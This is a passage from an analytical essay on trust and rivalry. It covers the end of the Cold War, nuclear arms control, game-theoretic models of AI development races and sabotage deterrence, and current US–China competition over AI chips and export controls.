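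Economic trouble can also lead a state to arm instead of retrenching. North Korea lost its Soviet subsidies in the early 1990s and suffered a famine, yet it spent scarce money on nuclear weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth claim to explain only the general Soviet decision to retrench, and accept that ideas may explain particular choices. Some of those choices were very important, including whether to use Soviet troops to save the East German government in 1989.

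### Did Gorbachev reassure the West?

Kydd applied his theory of reassurance to Gorbachev in 2000 and at greater length in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He argued that Gorbachev wanted security but many Western leaders didn't believe it. In his view, Western opinion shifted as Gorbachev took steps that an expansionist government would have been unlikely to take.

The invented figures below illustrate how this could work. In 1987, an American official thinks there is an 80% chance that the Soviet Union is greedy, and updates that estimate with Bayes' rule after each step.

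| Soviet step | Security-seeking states that would take it | Greedy states that would take it | Estimated chance that Moscow is greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | 90% | 50% | 69% |
| Leaving Afghanistan, 1988–89 | 80% | 40% | 53% |
| Troop and tank cuts, December 1988 | 60% | 20% | 27% |
| Letting Eastern Europe go, 1989 | 40% | 2% | 2% |

The official stays fairly suspicious until the last two steps, as the American government did. George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and reviewed policy for months before responding to Gorbachev's United Nations speech. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide NATO. Their doubts faded as Moscow gave up control of its allies.

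The political scientist Alan Collins argued in 1998 that Gorbachev's initiatives resembled GRIT, Osgood's plan of announced unilateral concessions. The test moratorium fits the plan closely, since Gorbachev announced it, invited a response and kept it up for eighteen months even though the United States continued testing. His later initiatives were more successful, perhaps because they were larger or because the earlier ones had prepared the way.

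The economic decline that Brooks and Wohlforth describe is a problem for Kydd's account, because a greedy government that was running out of money might also have cut its army and left Eastern Europe. The better this economic explanation is, the less can be inferred from the withdrawals about what Moscow wanted. If 20% of greedy governments in that position would have let Eastern Europe go, instead of 2%, the last step lowers the official's estimate only to about 16%.

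Scrapping Soviet tanks could calm the West whatever Moscow intended, because it reduced the Soviet ability to invade West Germany. Western governments were reassured about both Soviet aims and capabilities, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Changes inside the Soviet Union may have been more revealing. Gorbachev released the dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986 and held partly free elections in March 1989. Neither step saved much money or removed any missiles from Europe. A government that only wanted a breathing space before resuming the arms race would have had little reason to let voters defeat Communist Party officials.

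### Did the buildup delay the end?

Lebow and Stein (1995) argue in *Deterrence and the Cold War* that the superpowers prolonged their conflict by trying too hard to deter each other. They distinguish the reality of deterrence, which was leaders' fear of nuclear war, from the strategy of deterrence, which used arms buildups and threats to gain an advantage. They think this fear helped restrain both sides, but that peace also lasted because neither side was dissatisfied enough to want a war. They argue that the buildups and threats convinced each side that the other was reckless.

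To test whether American strength had restrained Moscow, researchers asked scholars and former officials to rank Soviet challenges by seriousness, then compared the rankings with the nuclear balance.

| Period | Nuclear balance | Soviet behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–52 | Clear American superiority | Serious challenges in central Europe and Korea |
| 1959–62 | Clear American superiority | Serious challenges in Berlin and Cuba |
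| 1979–82 | Rough parity | Lesser challenges in Africa and Afghanistan |
| 1982–85 | Parity, or a Soviet lead according to some Americans | Restraint |

This is roughly the opposite of what the deterrence model predicts. But Soviet armies in Europe were strong throughout, and Moscow may have been relying on them in the first two periods. The last row also covers the years of Reagan's buildup, so supporters of pressure could say the buildup was working. The ill health of Soviet leaders, three of whom died between November 1982 and March 1985, may also explain the restraint.

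Lebow and Stein also argue that a buildup strengthens hard-liners in the rival's capital. The Soviet buildup of the 1970s and the invasion of Afghanistan helped Reagan win in 1980 and justified his military spending. They think American pressure on Moscow was just as counterproductive. Gorbachev's early spending increases fit this claim, though he may have made them because he thought the defence industry could lead an economic recovery. But the Politburo chose Gorbachev, its youngest member, when Reagan's buildup was near its peak, so any strength the hard-liners gained from American pressure wasn't enough to keep him out. Nobody can say how much sooner the Cold War would have ended without the buildup.

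### Did anyone have a plan?

The historian James Graham Wilson argued in *The Triumph of Improvisation* (2014) that neither Reagan nor Gorbachev was carrying out a grand strategy. They and their advisers adapted to events, and the result was better than any of them had planned.

The documents largely support his view. Reagan's strategy directive of January 1983 called for resisting Soviet expansion, encouraging change inside the Soviet Union and negotiating, so almost any outcome could have counted as a success. Gorbachev increased military spending before he cut it. In Brooks and Wohlforth's account, he first hoped to retrench on favourable terms, then made unilateral concessions in the hope of a response. He still expected both alliances to dissolve and the Soviet Union to remain a superpower. He accepted something close to defeat only between 1989 and 1991.

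Gorbachev may have had little choice about the withdrawals of 1990 and 1991. Commentary's *Bush/Baker & Gorbachev* argues that from the summer of 1989 Soviet forces might not have obeyed an order to start a war at home or abroad, and that Gorbachev was reacting to a domestic situation he no longer controlled. If so, the withdrawals are much weaker evidence of his intentions than the troop cuts he announced in 1988, when he still had other options.

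The leaders improvised, but that doesn't explain why they kept improvising in the same direction. A shrinking economy was a reason on the Soviet side. On the American side, Reagan seems to have hated nuclear weapons.

### Who reassured whom?

Gorbachev gave up far more than Reagan or Bush, so most accounts treat him as the one who reassured the other side. But he also had to believe that the West would not attack a weakened Soviet Union. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) argues that Reagan's empathy and willingness to learn mattered more than his military buildup, and that he helped to win the Cold War by trying to end the arms race. At their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, he and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In Moscow in 1988, Reagan said that calling the Soviet Union an evil empire belonged to another time. Gorbachev took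 pride in this friendliness, but it did little for his position at home, according to The New York Review of Books.

Reagan's reassurance was mostly talk, and a hostile president could have said the same things. He kept SDI and went on testing nuclear weapons. His words may have persuaded Gorbachev because they came from a hawk, who had less to gain politically from sounding friendly, or because sincerity is harder to fake in long private meetings than in speeches. The Soviet nuclear arsenal probably helped too. Brooks and Wohlforth note that it gave Moscow a margin of safety, which made retreat easier for many officials to accept. In stag hunt terms, nuclear weapons limited what Gorbachev could lose by cooperating, so he needed less trust to do it.

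Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes the end of the Cold War as a process of growing trust. Comparing Gorbachev's dealings with Germany and Japan supports this view. In July 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and Germany paid generously towards the cost of withdrawing his troops. Japan was also rich and wanted back four islands that the Soviet Union had seized in 1945, but Gorbachev did not return them. If money had been all that mattered, he would have had good reason to make a bargain with Japan too. His relations with West Germany were much warmer, though he also had less control over events in Germany than over the islands.

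From Moscow's side, events partly supported the deterrence model's prediction that concessions invite further demands. Western governments accepted what Gorbachev offered and often asked for more. His military adviser, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, had supported the change of policy but became troubled by how slowly the West reciprocated. NATO survived and took in the whole of Germany, while the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, dissolved in 1991. The concessions led to that loss, but they did not expose the Soviet Union to invasion, which had been the main fear behind the alliance. No Western army attacked, and the treaties limited Western forces as well.

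### Rivals who are not in decline

People have drawn broad lessons from this one case. The Nation's *Cold War to Star Wars* reports a warning from Wesley Clark, a retired American general, that officials under George W. Bush expected force to spread democracy elsewhere because they overestimated the effect of military pressure on the Soviet Union.

Brooks and Wohlforth give several reasons why the Soviet Union was unusually sensitive to decline. It had one obvious rival to measure itself against, whereas Britain before 1914 could hope that its competitors would check each other. As the challenger, it had never come close to catching up. By the CIA's figures, which many economists thought too generous, its economy peaked in 1970 at 57% of the size of the American one. Its empire cost more each year, and the Hoover Institution puts the number of its military personnel abroad in the early 1980s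 at 800,000. All the most technologically advanced economies were on the other side.

A rival whose economy is keeping pace has none of these reasons to retreat. In the 1980s, the United States put pressure on a Soviet Union that was already looking for ways to cut its costs. The same pressure might lead a growing state to build more weapons. If a growing state shows restraint, its rival may suspect that it is only waiting until it is stronger, as some Americans suspected of China in the early 2000s.

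The lesson about reassurance is also hard to apply to other rivalries. Western leaders took several years to trust Gorbachev, even though each of his concessions also made them physically safer. A rival of equal strength would probably not offer so much without getting something comparable in return. If it did withdraw half a million men it could still afford to keep, that would be much better evidence of peaceful aims than the Soviet withdrawals were, because poverty would not explain it.

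## What changes when rivals share a danger

Two equally strong rivals may have no economic reason to give anything up, but they still have a reason for restraint if competing could ruin them both. A shared danger is a harm that would affect both sides and that their competition makes more likely. Nuclear war is the best-studied example. More recently, scholars have applied similar reasoning to races to build technologies that their makers might lose control of, such as very advanced AI.

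A shared danger makes a spiral more harmful. In the earlier threshold rule, threatening a security-seeking rival did 40 units of harm and conciliating a greedy one did 60, so firmness was the better choice once the chance that the rival was greedy passed 0.4. If a needless arms race also brings a risk of disaster equivalent to another 100 units of harm, the first figure rises to 140 and the threshold to 0.7. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be greedy should now conciliate.

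But conciliation can add to the danger too. If a greedy rival would respond to restraint by pushing ahead recklessly, the cost of conciliating it might also rise by 100, to 160. The threshold would then be 140/300, or 0.47, which is not much higher than before. A common danger favours conciliation only if firmness raises the risk of disaster more than conciliation does.

A greedy state can also use the danger to bargain. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 20 to the defender and 30 to the challenger, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The defender should accept a risk of war of up to 2% rather than yield, and the challenger up to 3%. If the risk grows with each step of the crisis, the defender gives way first. If the defender's leaders decide that they would lose 2,000 in a war, they will stop at 1%. The government that takes the danger more seriously is easier to coerce, so its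 rival has a reason to look careless.

### Nuclear war

In the late 1950s, Americans who said that their country shared interests with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on communism. *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (Jervis, 1991) credits Thomas Schelling, Morton Halperin and others with a bolder claim, that hostile states have common interests even in military policy, where most people expected the sharpest conflict. Both superpowers could lose a nuclear war, and a government that feared losing its missiles to a surprise attack might fire them early. Each therefore had a reason to want the other's missiles safe from such an attack.

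Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose a state would lose 80 by striking first, 100 by being struck first, and nothing if peace held. It should strike only if it thinks the other side is more than 80% likely to attack. Arms control was meant to narrow the gap between 80 and 100, for example by making missiles harder to destroy.

Jervis thought this analysis left out how a state expects to fare if there is no war, which also mattered for challengers driven by need. If the same state expects to lose 75 even if there is peace, it should strike once it thinks the chance that it will be attacked is more than 20%.

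Making nuclear weapons safer from attack also gives a greedy state an opportunity. If neither side would ever start a nuclear war over a limited provocation, an aggressor may feel free to start a smaller war. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this the stability-instability paradox. Jervis replied that nobody can be sure a small war will stay small, so some fear remains at every level of conflict. He concluded that arms control has a natural limit, because leaders who came to think crises were quite safe would provoke more of them, or take bolder steps to put the same pressure on the other side.

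In "Security Regimes" (1982), Jervis asked when rivals will form a security regime, in which each follows rules of restraint because it believes the others will too. He thought the great powers must prefer a regulated world, believe the others do too, see both war and pursuing security alone as harmful, and not regard expansion as the way to be safe. His best example was the Concert of Europe, in which the powers that had defeated Napoleon consulted each other and limited their demands. He doubted that the superpowers had such a regime, since each side's immediate interest in avoiding nuclear war could explain most of their restraint.

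Fearing the same danger does not resolve the dispute between rivals that creates it. In 1991 Jervis found it hard to name a war that both sides would have wanted to call off as soon as it started. He also noted that the great advances in arms control came with Gorbachev's domestic changes in the Soviet Union rather than with better-designed treaties.

### Racing to build something dangerous

Nuclear deterrence is mostly about whether states will use weapons they already have, but in a race for a new technology, disaster might come from building it too hastily.

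Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

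The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *d*, raises its chance of winning by *d/μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team cares by *e* whose AI it is. The cut also makes disaster more likely by *d* if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain, *se/μ*, equals the cost, 1/*n*, so that:

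*s = μ/(en)*

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would be better off if they agreed on full safety, but each could then gain by reducing its own safety level slightly.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

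| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always helps in this model. Extra teams usually make things worse, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only unskilled teams take big risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

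Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' skill. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Letting teams know each other's skill can lower or raise the risk. At enmity 0.5, it lowers the risk for two teams from 56% to 42%, but if *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. This complicates arms control, which depends on rivals showing each other what they are doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

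In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races. In less decisive ones it is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has little to gain by cutting corners. They also found that states take less care when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, since each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

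Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to make the Americans more accommodating. But he never backed up the boast, and the US Air Force overestimated the Soviet force. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000. The case shows how a hidden weakness can speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

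*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models another effect of a state's position in the race. In the model, states learn over time how to use a technology more safely, and each must decide whether to wait before using it. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. But a capable state that is behind a bitter enemy may risk using a technology it barely understands. This can make the race more dangerous than if the two states were level.

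Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the danger. In an invented example, a powerful weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so both sides use a weaker one with a 5% chance. If research cuts the 30% to 15%, both may decide that the powerful weapon is now worth the risk, which would triple the chance of disaster from 5% to 15%. Further research would help once it made the powerful weapon safe enough. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager suggest another remedy: the state that is behind gives up one technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, most countries forgo nuclear weapons and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology.

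Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness in a real race, so these models can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk but can't predict how large the risk will be. They also leave out the possibility that a losing state will attack the leader's project.

### Deterring a race by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) centre their plan on the possibility that rivals share a danger from superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that if one state builds it and keeps control, that state may be able to dominate every other. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.

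Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could fairly easily sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, by secretly degrading the computer runs that train the AI, by open cyberattack, or by bombing data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to make such a bid. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to them, MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They think it could be stable if states made clear how they would escalate, built data centres far from cities and let others see what goes on in them.

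MAIM applies the deterrence model to one forbidden move. Its appeal is that it requires no trust, because a greedy state and a frightened one would both have to worry about sabotage. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until after it is attacked, while a state under MAIM has to attack before its rival's project is finished, relying on what its spies can learn.

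Suppose 5 of every 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and intelligence services flag 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. They will flag about 14 projects, and only about a third of the alarms will be real. A government that acts at once will often attack an ordinary business, but it may wait too long if it holds out for better evidence. In April 2025 David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, set out changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

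*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. But if hardened data centres made AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A state might also expect its rivals to sabotage its AI industry even if it stayed away from superintelligence. The threat of sabotage would then give it no reason to hold back, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma.

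The measures Hendrycks and colleagues recommend deal with part of this. Openness would reduce false alarms, and a strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people. However, an attacker could also use that openness to find targets. If both sides prepare to disable each other's computers at short notice, each may see the other's preparations as the start of a wider war, which is the security dilemma again. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A state may therefore also fail to carry out this kind of threat.

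### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to win the race for human-level AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone with good reason to race for superintelligence has a stronger reason not to.

Katzke and Futerman say the case for racing to build superintelligence depends on two assumptions. One is that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

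The most immediate danger is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. Keeping the project secret wouldn't prevent this, because China could steal the results and keep up if its spying succeeded, and might attack if it couldn't keep up. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the players who were behind regularly ended up fighting the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

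The race could also end with nobody in control of the AI. Only very fast progress would produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would catch up or interfere if progress were slow. That speed would leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if control worked, the few people who had it would gain the same advantage over their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

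Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (On the usual reading, their payoff table has the last two figures reversed, but their text describes this game.) If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) for racing, so a state should hold back whenever *p* is above one ninth.

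So little trust is enough because being left behind is only slightly worse than racing, at 0 against 1. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption of a decisive advantage, which should make being left behind a catastrophe. If being left behind were worth −20, *p* would have to exceed 72%. If a race between the two were also worth −15, the threshold would fall to about 38%. The argument therefore depends on how the danger of racing compares with the danger of losing, not just on both being large.

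In another of their own examples, an American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It treats both outcomes as equally disastrous, so it races. If racing also carried a 15% chance of war, the danger of racing would rise to 23.5%, and the government should hold back. Even without the risk of war, it should hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China going ahead to 5%.

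As in Kydd's model, a greedy state may be in a prisoner's dilemma instead, preferring to race alone over mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman assume that no state is greedy, which is fair against opponents who say America must race purely to protect itself. But a government can't assume that its rival isn't greedy. They also don't claim to answer people who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, since no single project would then bring a decisive advantage.

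Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) have since supported the conclusion by a different route. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such a model can show that restraint would be rational if governments held certain beliefs about the danger, but not that they hold them.

### When shared danger produces restraint

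A shared danger restrains rivals only if both sides believe in it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations made this look very unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that some worry lasted until the first test. The Americans went ahead with that test in July 1945, even though Germany had already surrendered and the danger threatened every country. They did so partly because the people who knew of the danger had decided it was small and other countries had no say.

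Each side also has to think that it can't escape the danger alone. The superpowers could limit their missiles because neither could protect its cities. Reagan's proposed missile shield might have changed that. In an AI race, a government may trust its own engineers far more than its rival's. Suppose it puts its own chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 2% and its rival's at 30%. It may accept that superintelligence is dangerous and see the danger as a reason to build it first. The rival may make the same calculation with the figures reversed.

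Finally, each side has to be able to detect cheating by the other. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and Moscow secretly expanded its germ weapons programme even though an escaped disease would also have threatened its own people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the military cause only in 1992.

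Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that cheating in AI can be detected, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They suggest adding whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. They also think inspectors could tell such a project from civilian AI, which would let states prove their restraint without revealing other secrets. That is harder to accept if, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, large companies are already funding several projects that aim at superintelligence. Satellites can locate a data centre but can't show what kind of AI is being trained there. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread the work over many smaller sites or needed much less computing power.

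## Which model fits US–China competition in AI

The United States and China have the two strongest AI industries, and each government suspects the other of wanting more than safety. If China is mainly frightened, cutting off its supply of advanced chips may push it to compete harder. But if it wants to dominate Asia whether or not it is safe, selling it those chips may help it do so. Chinese leaders also have to judge whether the United States is mainly frightened or wants to dominate.

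### What counts as arming

Companies train leading AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. A government can strengthen itself by getting more chips, building data centres or putting AI to military use. It can also try to stop its rival from doing these things, as the United States has done with export controls since October 2022.

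Chip controls protect the United States only by leaving China with less computing power, so they harm China even if the motive is purely defensive. Jervis's householder, by contrast, took nothing from his neighbours when he barred his windows.

Civilian and military uses of AI are hard to separate because the same chips serve both. A data centre that designs medicines this month could train a targeting system next month and would look the same from above. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council as saying that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons, to counter the size of China's forces. This puts the rivalry in the row of Jervis's table where attacking and defending forces look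 alike. Nobody knows yet whether AI will favour attack or defence, so the rivalry could belong either in his most dangerous world, where attack has the advantage, or in the milder one where defence does.

American officials have mostly dealt with this problem by regulating customers instead of uses. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the newest rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products and posts. Otherwise it applies based on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese drug company and a supplier to the Chinese army face the same limit.

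China has begun to restrict its own exports on similar grounds. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reported that in November 2026 China announced it would require licences to export certain legged robots, which its commerce ministry said could do reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The thresholds listed in *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) include a top speed of at least 20 km/h and stable operation at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below. Such a robot would be useful to a mountain rescue team as well as an army.

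### How Washington reads Beijing

Under the test in Glaser's *Fear Factor*, the answer depends largely on whether China is insecure. Glaser argued in 2011 that the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons should keep both countries fairly safe, and that Taiwan was the main source of danger. In 2015 he proposed that Washington give up its commitment to defend Taiwan in return for Chinese concessions elsewhere in the region. AI could weaken the protection that the ocean and nuclear weapons provide. The ocean doesn't stop cyberattacks, and a system that made submarines easy to find would threaten a country's ability to retaliate. Even if China wanted only to be safe, it would then have good reason to keep up in AI.

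Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thinks American talk of a race is part of the danger. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave warned that such talk could encourage haste and discourage cooperation even if nobody was racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and he feared that believing in such a race could start one.

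Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, take the opposite view. In *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), they argue that no American restraint will satisfy Xi Jinping's global ambitions, citing his speeches and his support for Russia during its war in Ukraine. They compare managing the competition to the détente of the 1970s and want the United States to try to win, as they think Reagan did. But China's economy, unlike the Soviet Union's in the 1980s, can support a long contest.

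Chinese conduct in the South China Sea supports their suspicion. Xi said at the White House in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the Spratly chain, but China later put missiles and military aircraft facilities on some of them. Taiwan is harder to interpret. Beijing would presumably want it even if China were perfectly safe, which makes China greedy on this issue, but Chinese leaders regard the island as their own territory. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argued in *What Does China Want?* (2025) that China's aims are long-standing and limited. If they are right, China may still try to take Taiwan, but that would not be a first step towards conquering Japan.

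In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley describe China as closer to Glaser's insecure greedy state. They argue that China wants to dominate Asia but has a slowing economy, an ageing population and a growing number of opponents. Its leaders may therefore gamble before their chances get worse. Brands and Beckley cite imperial Germany and Japan as precedents.

The Japanese precedent gives both hawks and doves a reason to worry about chip controls. In the earlier example, an embargo made the challenger's attack less likely to succeed but also made doing nothing much worse. If China could neither buy advanced chips nor make enough of its own, it might think it had less to lose in a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. But China can still buy many chips and is building its own industry, so it is in a much better position than Japan was when its navy had two years of fuel.

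### How Beijing reads Washington

In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He had some evidence for this. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Earlier policy had been to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Within a month of Sullivan's speech, the United States imposed export controls on advanced chips.

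Chinese officials still object to this aim. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, says that "fairness" between the two countries includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". American officials describe the lead as protection. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Either a state that wanted only security or one that wanted to dictate terms to everyone else might seek such a lead.

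Chinese leaders also have reason to fear for their own rule. Pottinger and Gallagher's description of victory includes Chinese people looking for a form of government that doesn't depend on repression. Neither man speaks for the current administration, but Chinese leaders can't be sure how many people in Washington share that goal, or who will be president in 2029.

American aims are arguably more limited. Washington has continued to license some advanced chips. Bessent repeated in a speech on 10 November 2026 that his government wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

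Analysts in both countries have attributed the other's conciliatory moves to weakness. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) said Xi's talk of "strategic stability" in May appeared to be an attempt to buy time and strategic space. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared it was losing the race. Both explanations are plausible, but neither identifies the other side's aims, since a frightened state would want time as much as a greedy one. They also fit Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's survey experiments, in which both publics saw only their own side's moves as defensive.

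### Moves and responses since October 2022

| Date | American move | Chinese move |
|---|---|---|
| **October–December 2022** | Controls on advanced chips and the tools to make them | Complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| **2023** | Tighter chip limits in October | Curbs on the American chipmaker Micron, then export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite |
| **December 2024** | Wider controls, including memory chips for AI | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
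| **April–May 2025** | Very high tariffs, and a halt to sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | Matching tariffs and export licences for rare earths, then a partial truce |
| **July–August 2025** | Permission to sell the H20 again | Official pressure on companies not to buy it |
| **September–October 2025** | Controls extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Much broader rare earth controls, then a truce that suspended both |
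| **December 2025** | Permission to sell the more powerful H200 | Few orders |

The first four rows look like a spiral. In 2022 Beijing responded to the US controls with a legal complaint, and two years later it cut off minerals that American industry needed. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

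An American hawk could explain the same events with the deterrence model. Washington backed down in the spring of 2025 and allowed H20 sales in July, then in October Beijing announced its broadest mineral controls yet. But those controls came ten days after the American rule on subsidiaries, so Beijing could call them a reply. A Chinese hawk would conclude that retaliation works. After the leaders met in South Korea at the end of October, both governments suspended their latest measures, whereas in a spiral we would expect each side to add more.

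The controls didn't create China's wish to make its own chips, either. The government had set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began, with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund in 2019 had about 204 billion, 47% more than the first, and a third in 2024 had 344 billion, 69% more than the second. The controls may have caused some of that acceleration. The second fund also followed earlier American sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, so its increase may have been partly a response to pressure too.

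### Is China racing for AGI?

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called it his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, talked in September 2025 about going beyond it to superintelligence.

China's government has put more emphasis on using AI widely. Its 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The August 2025 "AI Plus" plan set targets for AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Neither plan describes a crash programme to reach AGI before the United States.

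The weak demand for H200s is evidence that China is not racing to build AGI. A government that expected the first AGI to decide the contest within a few years would probably want every good chip it could get. Bessent noted "a paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state racing for AGI would turn down most of the chips, and a 60% chance that a state not racing would do so. Starting from even odds, the chance that China is racing then falls to 25%. These percentages are invented, and Beijing might also refuse American chips because it suspects hidden tracking or wants to avoid depending on a supplier that can cut it off.

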